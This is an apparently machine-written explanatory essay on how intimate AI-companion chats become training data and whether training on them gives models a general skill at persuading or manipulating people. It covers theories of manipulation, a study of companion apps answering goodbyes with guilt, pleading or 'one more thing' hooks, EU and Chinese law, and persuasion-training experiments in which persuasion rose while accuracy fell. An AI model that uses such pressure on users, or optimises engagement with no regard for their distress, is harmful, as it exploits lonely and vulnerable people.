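# What AI models learn from intimate companion conversations, and how it could be used to persuade or manipulate

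## How intimate conversations become training data

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend, partner, confidant or fictional character in a relationship that continues from one conversation to the next. Companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika, Chai, Nomi and Kindroid are built for this purpose, and many people use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Users tell these systems about loneliness, desire, illness and shame, and many of the companies behind them train their models on what users write. Apart from the privacy concerns, a model trained on millions of these conversations might learn general ways to understand and influence people, which advertisers, fraudsters and propagandists could use on people who have never opened a companion app.

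### Who uses AI companions

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend on the definition. In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 US adults, 35% had tried a companion app at least once and 8% called themselves frequent users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from the same month by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of US adults online had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven personal purposes, from amusing themselves to romantic chat. Of these people, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.AI, so a good deal of intimate conversation takes place on products not sold as companions. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of adults using chatbots has risen to about half from a third in 2024.

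Estimates for young people differ even more. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people, 33% of whom said they had an AI companion. The British regulator Ofcom asked a narrower question and found that about 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot for company or to have someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

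Even so, the dedicated apps are large businesses. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimated that companion platforms receive between 1.1 and 2.2 billion visits a month worldwide, about 30% of them to romantic and sexual sites. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) notes that Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, and that the average user spent over an hour a day there. The company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. Even the little-known service Novi reached nearly 6.5 million people a month in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

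### What they disclose

In the Elon survey, 73% of companion users said they are open and honest with AI, and 39% had told it things they would not tell other people. Their examples included arguments over sex, a sexual orientation they hide, suicidal thoughts they keep from their therapist and past acts they are not proud of. Only 31% had much trust that the conversations stay private.

Donated chat logs give firmer evidence than surveys. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users who requested their own histories under European data protection law and donated 825,000 turns, each consisting of a message and its answer. A language model labelled each turn by the role the user gave ChatGPT. Users treated it as a companion in 14.2% of turns and revealed personal data in over 35% of those, compared with 18 to 20% of turns in which they used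 it as an assistant or adviser. The share of participants who used it as a companion in a given month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The participants were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each, and the automatic labels for personal data agreed with human judges 79% of the time, so the difference between roles is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *The Rise of AI Companions* (not the Elon survey of the same title), surveying 1,131 adult Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated 4,664 chat sessions. Emotional or social support appeared in 80.3% of sessions, romantic role-play in 68.0%, and role-play on illicit or taboo themes in 30.7%. Of the conversations with the deepest disclosure, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress, 18.0% with suicidal thoughts, and 17.5% with substance use. One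 user recalled foster parents who had called them "bad", and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent. People with fewer close ties disclosed more, so the material over-represents isolated people.

A companion's design affects how much users disclose. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews experiments in which people revealed more about themselves after a chatbot had revealed something about itself, although the benefits depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure fit the context. A companion with a troubled backstory is therefore fairly effective at drawing out personal information.

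### From a message to a model

Dana, a hypothetical user, tells her AI companion that she gives in whenever someone threatens to leave her. Her message can end up in three places.

The app first saves Dana's message, along with her account, the time and the rest of the conversation. This becomes part of her *record*, the stored conversations of an identifiable user. According to *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data*, a guide by the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, terms of use usually let the company collect chats, ratings and personal details. The record holds Dana's words exactly as she typed them, so any employee, hacker or buyer who obtains it learns something about Dana in particular. Phillips warns in *The Ticker Tape* that Character.AI's store of conversations may be sold or licensed now that the company has filed for bankruptcy protection.

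The second place is memory. The app runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Talking to the model does not change the weights, so on its own it would have no information about Dana the next day. To make the companion seem to remember her, the app keeps notes, perhaps "fears abandonment, yields under threat of separation", and inserts them before her next message, where she can't see them. Her *user profile* is what the system has noted or inferred about her and can use when talking to her.

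Even without written notes, what a user said earlier in a conversation can affect a chatbot's later replies. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with particular vulnerabilities, such as fear of abandonment, and varied how much these users confided before sending a matched later message. The four chatbots tested responded differently depending on what had come before, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of things. The difference tended to last for several turns after the conversation returned to trivial matters. Because the users were simulated, the experiment provides evidence about how chatbots behave but little evidence about how real users would react.

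The third place is the weights, which a message can reach by more than one route. A model first trains on a huge body of text, which gives it language and general knowledge. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model behaves. The simplest kind is fine-tuning. The developer picks a smaller set of example conversations, the model predicts each next word of the replies, and software adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

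Developers differ in whether they train on users' chats by default. Meta has described its procedure in unusual detail in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Software filtered real conversations for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and balanced the rest by language, length and character. Annotators then read conversation histories, chose the more engaging of two possible replies and rewrote poor ones. A user's message that passed the filter could become the prompt in a training example, paired with a reply that annotators had chosen or rewritten.

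Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers also train a *reward model*, which predicts how well a reply will score on some outcome. Meta's main one learned from the annotators' choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

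If the reward model gives two replies equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring reply, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices people made, and it can then grade millions of replies that nobody has read. The developer can use these scores to train the chatbot in two ways, both of which Meta used. In rejection sampling, the chatbot generates several answers to a real user's message, and the developer fine-tunes it on the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates replies, and the software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

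A reward model can also learn from what users do. Meta trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Nie and colleagues found such signals noisy, so they kept only the thumbs-up and continuation predictions, which they used to help choose training examples. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward. In seven-day randomized trials, seven of the eight models released after launch beat the baseline, and the best increased engagement depth by 19.4%.

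Chai had tried a cruder version years earlier, without annotators. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) automatically labelled replies in 50 million partial conversations by whether the user wrote back, asked for a different answer or gave a high star rating. Under the simplest rule, if Dana answers nineteen replies and leaves after the twentieth, the first nineteen count as successes and the last as a failure. A reply that comforted her counts the same as one that made her afraid to log off, if she answered both. The app then generated several candidate replies each time and showed the user the one with the highest predicted score. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over 30% more users came back.

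In that experiment, the learning took place in a small model separate from Chai's chatbot, which did not change. In its later form, the small model received only the last 256 tokens (word fragments) of a conversation, perhaps 200 words, yet it worked on new users. On a small scale, this is what a *general skill* would look like: an ability, stored in a model's weights, to read and influence people it has not encountered before. Irvine and colleagues demonstrated only a narrow ability, picking replies that keep people typing. Whether training on conversations produces anything broader is a separate question.

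Dana's contribution to such a skill would be one tiny adjustment to the model's weights among millions. The weights would contain no separate record of her, unless the model happened to memorise some of her words. If she deleted her account, the company could erase the record and the profile, but the adjustment would remain. If a general skill exists, its effect would appear in conversations with strangers who have never mentioned a fear of being left but whose messages resemble Dana's.

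### The argument in five premises

An ability is *dual-use* when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A companion that recognises Dana's fear of abandonment can reassure her before disagreeing with her, but a swindler posing as a lover needs the same ability to time a threat to leave. A developer therefore cannot easily train a model to do the first without also making it more capable of the second.

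The worry about companion training then rests on five premises:

1. These conversations reveal how people can be moved.
2. Training on them yields a general skill.
3. The skill makes a model better at changing what people believe or do.
4. The skill carries over to other users and other purposes.
5. Present law and technical tools do not stop this.

The argument depends on all of its premises. Without premise 2, for example, the remaining danger comes from records and profiles. That danger is serious but familiar, and privacy law is at least meant to address it. Without premise 4, the harm is limited to the companion app.

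### Do the conversations reveal how people can be moved?

The logs from ChatGPT and Character.AI don't settle Premise 1, because knowing a person's fears and secrets is not the same as knowing what changes that person's mind. Dana's sentence expresses her own theory about herself, and she may be wrong.

People reveal vulnerabilities in how they write as well as in what they admit, which closes part of the gap. Kwok and colleagues based their simulated users on patterns that clinical psychologists call early maladaptive schemas, such as expecting to be abandoned or feeling deeply defective, and they cite earlier work that identified related characteristics in naturally occurring disclosures. A model could learn the same thing about Dana without her confession if her other messages pointed to it.

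Unlike a diary or a search history, chat logs also show what the chatbot said and what the user did next. Karnam and colleagues found that in 18.3% of turns, ChatGPT ended a reply with a suggestion or question and the user took it up. In another 24.6%, the user did not take it up. The share of conversations with at least one accepted suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after the release of the GPT-4o model. Each of these turns is a small test of influence with a recorded result, and a company with millions of users holds an enormous number of them.

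Accepting a follow-up question is a very mild form of being influenced, though, and Chai and Meta mostly measured whether people kept talking or reacted well. None of these signals shows whether Dana went back to her boyfriend or lent him money. Some outcomes must still appear in the logs, because people return to their companion conversations. In the Elon survey, 53% of companion users turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and some of them presumably come back and say how it went. That evidence is patchy, and no developer's published method uses it the way Chai used replies and ratings.

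A more awkward objection is that much of the material is make-believe. If a user's character gives in when a vampire threatens to leave, that doesn't show how the user treats a partner. Lee and Joseph examined 2.1 million greetings, the opening messages that people write for the Character.AI bots they create. On a conservative count, roughly one in four belonged to an identifiable fandom. Toxic relationships and arranged marriages were recurring plots, and the greetings often cast the user as the less powerful party. If a model learned from such chats that people yield to domineering partners, it would have learned a convention of romance fiction. Irvine and colleagues fine-tuned Chai's chatbot on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland, so some of what keeps users on these apps is probably just good storytelling.

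Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. Only 11.8% of their participants gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, yet 51.0% described the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among people who said they came for entertainment, about 80% of the donated conversations included emotional support. These figures make it hard to sort users into those who role-play and those who confide. But they probably overstate how much users confide, because a language model classified the conversations and could easily have misclassified a scene in which one character consoles another as a user seeking comfort. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companion-like talk is sometimes part of the story. The same problem arises on general-purpose assistants. Role-play was the largest topic in the companion turns that Karnam and colleagues studied,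 at 43.3%, ahead of mental health at 24.3%.

Fictional dialogue reveals less about the person who typed it than sincere dialogue does. Fiction weakens the evidence from behaviour less, because someone playing a captive princess still makes a real decision to answer, to ask for a different reply or to come back the next evening. A developer could also try to separate out the sincere disclosures, and Nie and colleagues already sort messages by the user's underlying aim. Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form. The conversations contain many real vulnerabilities mixed with a great deal of invention, and they most reliably record whether a reply kept someone talking.

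## Where emotional support ends and manipulation begins

Chai's early training signal did not distinguish a comforting reply from a frightening one. Telling them apart requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *Persuasion*, in a broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fairly or unfairly. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgment or exploiting a weakness. Each part of that definition comes from a different theory, and none of the theories covers every case.

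### Accounts of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, reviews the main theories. One family holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Taken literally, that would cover little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, because someone who gives in to nagging is still thinking and choosing. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a looser version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. This fits misdirection, but people being guilt-tripped usually know what is happening. A still looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, is too broad because it would make graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview wrong.

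A second family of theories treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of them, for example through a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or guilt over something innocent. This explains what is wrong with a guilt trip even when the target recognizes it, but it doesn't easily account for emotional blackmail. A man who threatens to sulk if his wife goes out may mean it, so her belief about what will happen is accurate. Philosophers also disagree about whether the feeling must actually be faulty or only faulty in the manipulator's opinion, and a chatbot may have no opinion about what Dana ought to feel.

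Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covers the sulking husband. It says that people manipulate either by deceiving someone or by playing on a supposed weakness that leaves the person unable to resist. Dana's case fits well, since many people would ignore a chatbot's threat to leave and she would not. But Rudinow doesn't explain what deceiving someone and playing on a weakness have in common. His definition also needs a way to distinguish exploiting a weakness from making allowance for it, because a nurse who speaks softly to a frightened patient is adapting to a weakness too. Noggle argued in 2025 that both kinds of manipulation work by inducing a mistake. Pressure does so by getting people to act against their better judgment.

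These theories were built for human manipulators, who usually want something and know it. Michael Klenk's 2022 account suits software better. He argues that a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method shows that person a reason to go along. Manipulation in this sense requires carelessness but not a plan. A reward model trained only on whether users reply fits this description, because its training ignores whether a message gives them such a reason. Some philosophers would still say that software without intentions can only do something that resembles manipulation. The distinction makes no practical difference to Dana, but it matters for deciding whom to blame.

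### Three hard cases

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she is about to hurt herself, and she stops when it replies that her younger brother would blame himself for the rest of his life. Under the hidden-influence theory, this isn't manipulation, because nothing about the appeal is hidden. Under the trickery theory, it is manipulation if the chatbot has no information about her brother and made this up, but not if he really would blame himself, because her guilt is then a response to a true and important fact. Under Rudinow's definition, it is probably manipulation either way, because the reply plays on the one thing she can't bear.

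Few people would want the companion to have held back, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position that handles this fairly well. Manipulation is presumed wrong, but a great enough good can outweigh the wrong, and a method that doesn't manipulate would still be better if one were available. On this view, whether a reply is manipulative is a separate question from whether the chatbot should have sent it.

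Another difficulty is whether a user believes a companion that says it will miss her when she leaves. The model does nothing on her behalf between messages, so it is hard to see what missing her would consist of. If she takes the sentence literally and stays out of guilt, she has been tricked. If she is role-playing with a vampire character, the line is part of the story, and playing on the emotions in drama is one of the encyclopedia's examples of influence that isn't wrong. Many Character.AI users seem to treat such lines as both sincere and fictional. The rest of the message therefore matters more than the claim to have feelings. "I'll miss you, please stay" uses the feeling to pressure her, which "I'll miss you, sleep well" does not.

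In the third case, a companion tells a lonely user that it's sorry she has had such a hard week, and that with the paid tier they could talk all night. Every word may be true, and she can see that it is an offer. The weakness theory seems to condemn the offer because it appeals to her loneliness, but shops also sell heaters to people who are cold, and that isn't manipulation. If anything is hidden, it is the motive, since the companion talks like a friend while serving a seller's interest. Klenk's test is the most useful here. If the app would make the same offer to a user whom all-night conversations were making more isolated, then it is indifferent to whether she has any reason to accept, and the sympathy is only a sales technique. One conversation can't show whether this is so; someone would have to compare what the app recommends to people who would benefit with what it recommends to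 people who wouldn't.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The second case has been the easiest to study. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected each of six apps' replies to 200 goodbyes. The language model GPT-4o played the users, although the abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells". In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

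The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The reported average of 37.4% covers only these five apps. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, sent no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative messages only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also ask. Without those messages, about a quarter of replies still count as manipulative. At the other extreme, some chatbots described grabbing the user by the arm.

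The study doesn't show that training for engagement taught the apps to do this. Chai, which had pioneered training on whether users reply, had the lowest rate of the five. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' written instructions to the chatbot or fine-tuning. Romance fiction in the training text could also produce clingy characters.

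To measure how manipulative farewells affect people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones taken from the audit, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent |
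|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Promise of "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 |

Curiosity explained much of why the "one more thing" message kept people talking. In all five groups, some of the extra messages came from angry participants telling the chatbot off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot as they left.

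Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so the study can't show that a message overrode anyone's real wish to leave. The neutral farewell also gave them nothing to respond to, while the hook made "What is it?" an obvious reply. Some of the difference is probably the ordinary effect of leaving a sentence unfinished. Even the strongest message extended the conversation by less than a minute and a half.

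The follow-up experiment may matter more for companion training. Among 1,160 adults from a nationally representative US sample, the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Everyone received the same sentence, which required no relationship with the person or knowledge of them. Some manipulation is crude enough to need no skill at reading people, so a model that reads people better would add to the danger only if it manipulated them more effectively than these crude methods do.

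There is less evidence on how users react afterwards. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the grabbed arm and 70 after "I exist solely for you". After the "one more thing" message it was 43, not significantly different from neutral, although participants rated that message as more manipulative. So the tactic that held people longest did not measurably increase the company's risk of losing users in this experiment. Whether real users leave, or come to resent the app over months, remains unstudied, and De Freitas and colleagues list long-term effects as a question for future work.

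### Why the same ability can help people

AI companions also help people, partly through the same means. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research finding that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. The evidence for therapy chatbots comes from stronger study designs. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either four weeks with a chatbot called Therabot or a place on a waiting list. Those with Therabot improved more, and their symptoms of depression fell by about half on average. Comparison with a waiting list favors the chatbot, because it can't separate the chatbot's skill from the benefit of getting any attention. Its developers also trained Therabot on therapy dialogues they wrote for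 the purpose, so its success doesn't show that a helpful chatbot needs users' private conversations.

AI dialogue can also change beliefs for the better. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then argued with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, and the model responded to the evidence they had given. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Answering someone's reasons with accurate facts is among the least manipulative forms of influence, but it still requires the model to work out what that particular person finds convincing.

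A small calculation shows how one reading of a person can serve opposite purposes. Suppose a system can estimate, for each reply *r* it might send Dana, the chance that she stays online and the chance that she ends up distressed. It then ranks the replies by

$$\text{score}(r) = P(\text{stays} \mid r) - w \cdot P(\text{distressed} \mid r)$$

where *w* is the weight the developer puts on distress. Say that hinting at a break-up would keep her online with a probability of 0.9 and distress her with a probability of 0.8, while wishing her good night would give 0.2 and 0.1. With *w* at zero, the hint wins by 0.9 to 0.2. With *w* at 2, the hint scores −0.7 and the good night scores 0. Every prediction about Dana is the same in both cases, and only the weight has changed. Chatbots don't literally carry out this sum, but the developer's choice of reward has much the same effect.

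Support and manipulation clearly share the ability to predict how a given person will react to a given message, but the overlap has limits. A developer who measured only whether users stayed would have no data for estimating distress, so a model trained that way might be good at holding Dana's attention and poor at comforting her. A manipulator can also do without much of what a therapist needs, such as a sense of when to let a subject drop.

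### What the law prohibits

Because the same ability can be used to support or manipulate people, lawmakers have mostly banned particular uses of it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act contains two relevant bans, and the European Commission has issued guidelines on interpreting them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). China's rules for companion services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article.

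| Rule | What a regulator must show |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Their aim or effect was to impair people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decided as they otherwise would not have. Significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | The system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The aim or effect was to distort behaviour materially. Significant harm followed or was reasonably likely. |
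| China, Article 8 | The provider used emotional manipulation or similar means to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' legitimate rights and interests. A separate ban covers excessive catering to users, induced dependency or addiction, and damage to their real relationships. |
| China, Articles 19–20 | A user asked to leave, and the provider did not stop the service promptly or obstructed the exit by continuing the interaction. |

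In the EU, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to a national market surveillance authority, which then investigates. Nobody has to prove that the company meant to manipulate. The Commission's guidelines mention a system that picks up manipulative techniques because its training data contain many instances of them, or because the people who train it rate them highly. Critics of companion training fear something similar. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. The ban applies only to systems that deploy these techniques, so a model that is merely able to use them doesn't violate it.

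Most complaints would struggle to show enough harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the overall threshold as high, and the Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly because the fines are so large, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Of the three hard cases, the appeal to guilt that prevents self-harm is the easiest, because an intervention that averts harm does not meet the harm condition. The paid tier would probably escape the prohibition too. In the guidelines' example of advertisements that exploit emotional dependency, the victims make significantly harmful financial decisions, and a monthly subscription is seldom that harmful.

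A manipulative goodbye that keeps a user chatting for 80 more seconds would also fail to meet the harm condition on its own. The Commission's example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, with suicidal behaviour among the possible results. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can build up over time, so a case could rest on months of such messages. The regulator would then need evidence linking the messages to the dependence and the dependence to the harm, and nobody has yet done the long-term research needed to provide it.

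Article 5(1)(b) does not list loneliness among the vulnerabilities it covers, although it seems suited to protecting lonely users. The Commission interprets a "specific" social or economic situation as membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty. Galli and Novelli argue for a much wider reading, in which everyone who talks to an AI system is vulnerable to some degree, depending on how its designers built it. That reading would cover companion users, but also nearly everyone else. Under the Commission's reading, a lonely adult who belongs to none of the listed groups has to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, also covers the exploitation of other vulnerabilities.

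China's Article 8 does not require the harm to be significant, so the sympathetic sales pitch is easier to challenge there. A regulator would still have to argue that buying the subscription was an unreasonable decision, and people disagree about that even when no chatbot is involved. The rules also exclude services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as work assistants, and this could leave out some general-purpose products that people use as confidants. The fines are much smaller than Europe's, reaching about US$15,000 for serious cases and US$30,000 where a violation endangers life or health and causes damage. The authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service.

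A regulator has to prove far less under the Chinese rule on leaving than under any of the others. A log showing that a user asked to leave and the companion carried on is enough, without a theory of manipulation or proof of harm. A court might have to decide whether "I'm going to head off now" counts as a request to exit, since the rule is aimed at things like on-screen buttons, voice commands and keywords. If it does count, an app that responds by promising "one more thing" probably violates the rule as soon as it sends the message.

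## What training on conversations teaches a model about people

Premise 2 is that training on companion conversations gives a model a general skill at reading and influencing people. What the model learns depends on whether the developer trains it to imitate the replies, to predict how people responded, or to produce whatever people rewarded, and these methods have had different results. The most thorough experiments used political arguments instead of intimate conversations, so they mainly show what happens when a developer sets out to train for persuasion and has the right data.

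### Training a model to change minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for two to ten turns, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to persuade them without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about dogs, office work or another neutral topic. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

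The models changed people's opinions even without special training. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 3.6 points more than the message did. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers then tried to make models more persuasive by training them on conversations from the first experiment, starting with imitation of the most successful ones. To select these, they predicted each participant's final rating from the initial rating, the issue and personal details such as age and party, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They fine-tuned two of Meta's downloadable Llama models on about 9,000 of these conversations. Persuasion increased by 0.26 points, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

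A reward model worked much better. The researchers took 56,283 conversations, cut each one off after every turn, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from the conversation so far how persuasive the full conversation would be. It was also trained to predict the person's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation, which helped prevent it from memorising examples. In the later experiments, the reward model picked each reply from at least 12 candidates, much as Chai's did. On the two Llama models, this added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3.

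In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the smaller Llama went from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat a far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This comparison overstates the small model's own ability, though, because a specially trained GPT-4o was choosing its replies.

Imitation copies everything in a successful conversation, including the parts that did nothing and the cases in which the person would have come round anyway. The reward model learned from failures too. Its benefit was smaller on commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, where it averaged 0.63 points on top of 9.8, and one of the two experiments found no gain at all. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A simplified calculation shows why that would matter. If the true effects of the 12 candidates follow a bell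 curve, the expected gain from showing the top-rated one is

$$\text{gain} \approx 1.63 \times \rho \times \sigma$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects and *ρ* is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and those effects. The number 1.63 is how many standard deviations the best of 12 random draws lies above the average, on average. If a chatbot's 12 replies are nearly identical, *σ* is close to zero and even a perfect judge gains almost nothing.

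In October 2026, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues reported nearly the opposite pattern in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Some of the texts came from a small Llama model at successive stages of training. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests for persuasive writing. Fine-tuning it next on persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other, but this produced no detectable further increase.

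The gain from imitation is hard to interpret because the model was compared with one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. No group read texts from the original Llama, so part of the improvement may have come from the model writing ordinary arguments again. The pairs in the last stage also came from the same data as the previous stage, which left little new to learn. Texts by GPT-4 persuaded no better than neutral ones, whereas a single message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in the British experiments. Imitation may well help a model that already argues badly, but the British results, which come from far more people and a cleaner baseline, suggest that training on measured reactions works better.

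### What made the models persuasive

In the British experiments, each model was also instructed to use one of eight strategies. The most effective instruction, to offer new facts and evidence, moved people's views by 10.6 points. An instruction only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Two strategies that depend on understanding the listener did worse than that: moral reframing, which presents a policy as an expression of the person's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the person's views before arguing with them. Giving the model facts about its listener added only 0.43 points on average.

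This counts against the idea that companion conversations are crucial to persuasion, because such conversations seem most likely to teach a model what people value and feel. But the topics were policies such as reaching net zero emissions, which a participant may know little about, so a new fact can matter. A model urging Dana to forgive her boyfriend, or to send a stranger money, has few statistics to cite. The models may also have carried out the psychological strategies badly. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to check that the models followed their instructions, but did not compare its judgments with a person's.

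The reward model seems to have learned more than a preference for facts. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation on the Llama models, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 points, or roughly a seventh of its 2.32-point gain. The estimate is crude because the rate comes from comparing prompts, not individual replies. The rest of the gain could have come from better-chosen facts or better timing, and would include the effect of any skill the reward model acquired at reading people.

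Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims on the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that makes many claims seems to get more of them wrong.

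### Training on what users reward

To build their reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues needed each person's opinion before and after the conversation. Companion apps don't routinely collect these opinions, so their developers train on the reactions they can record. Irvine and colleagues compared several of these reactions at Chai by changing only what the reward model learned to predict. They used the same chatbot each time and followed new users for thirty days.

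| What the reward model predicted | Increase in conversation length | Increase in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different answer | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that prolonged conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. All three learned from the same users on the same app, but what each learned about influencing people depended on which reaction Chai chose to count.

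Chai's results also show that what a reward model learns can carry over from one system to another. The company tested its reward model on Pygmalion, a chatbot that other developers had fine-tuned differently from the same starting model. Conversations lengthened by about as much as they had on Chai's own chatbot. Training the reward model on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while giving it ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) added about 5. The benefit of extra data had not levelled off at 24 million examples. Chai's chatbot was weak by current standards, and a reward model might improve a modern one less.

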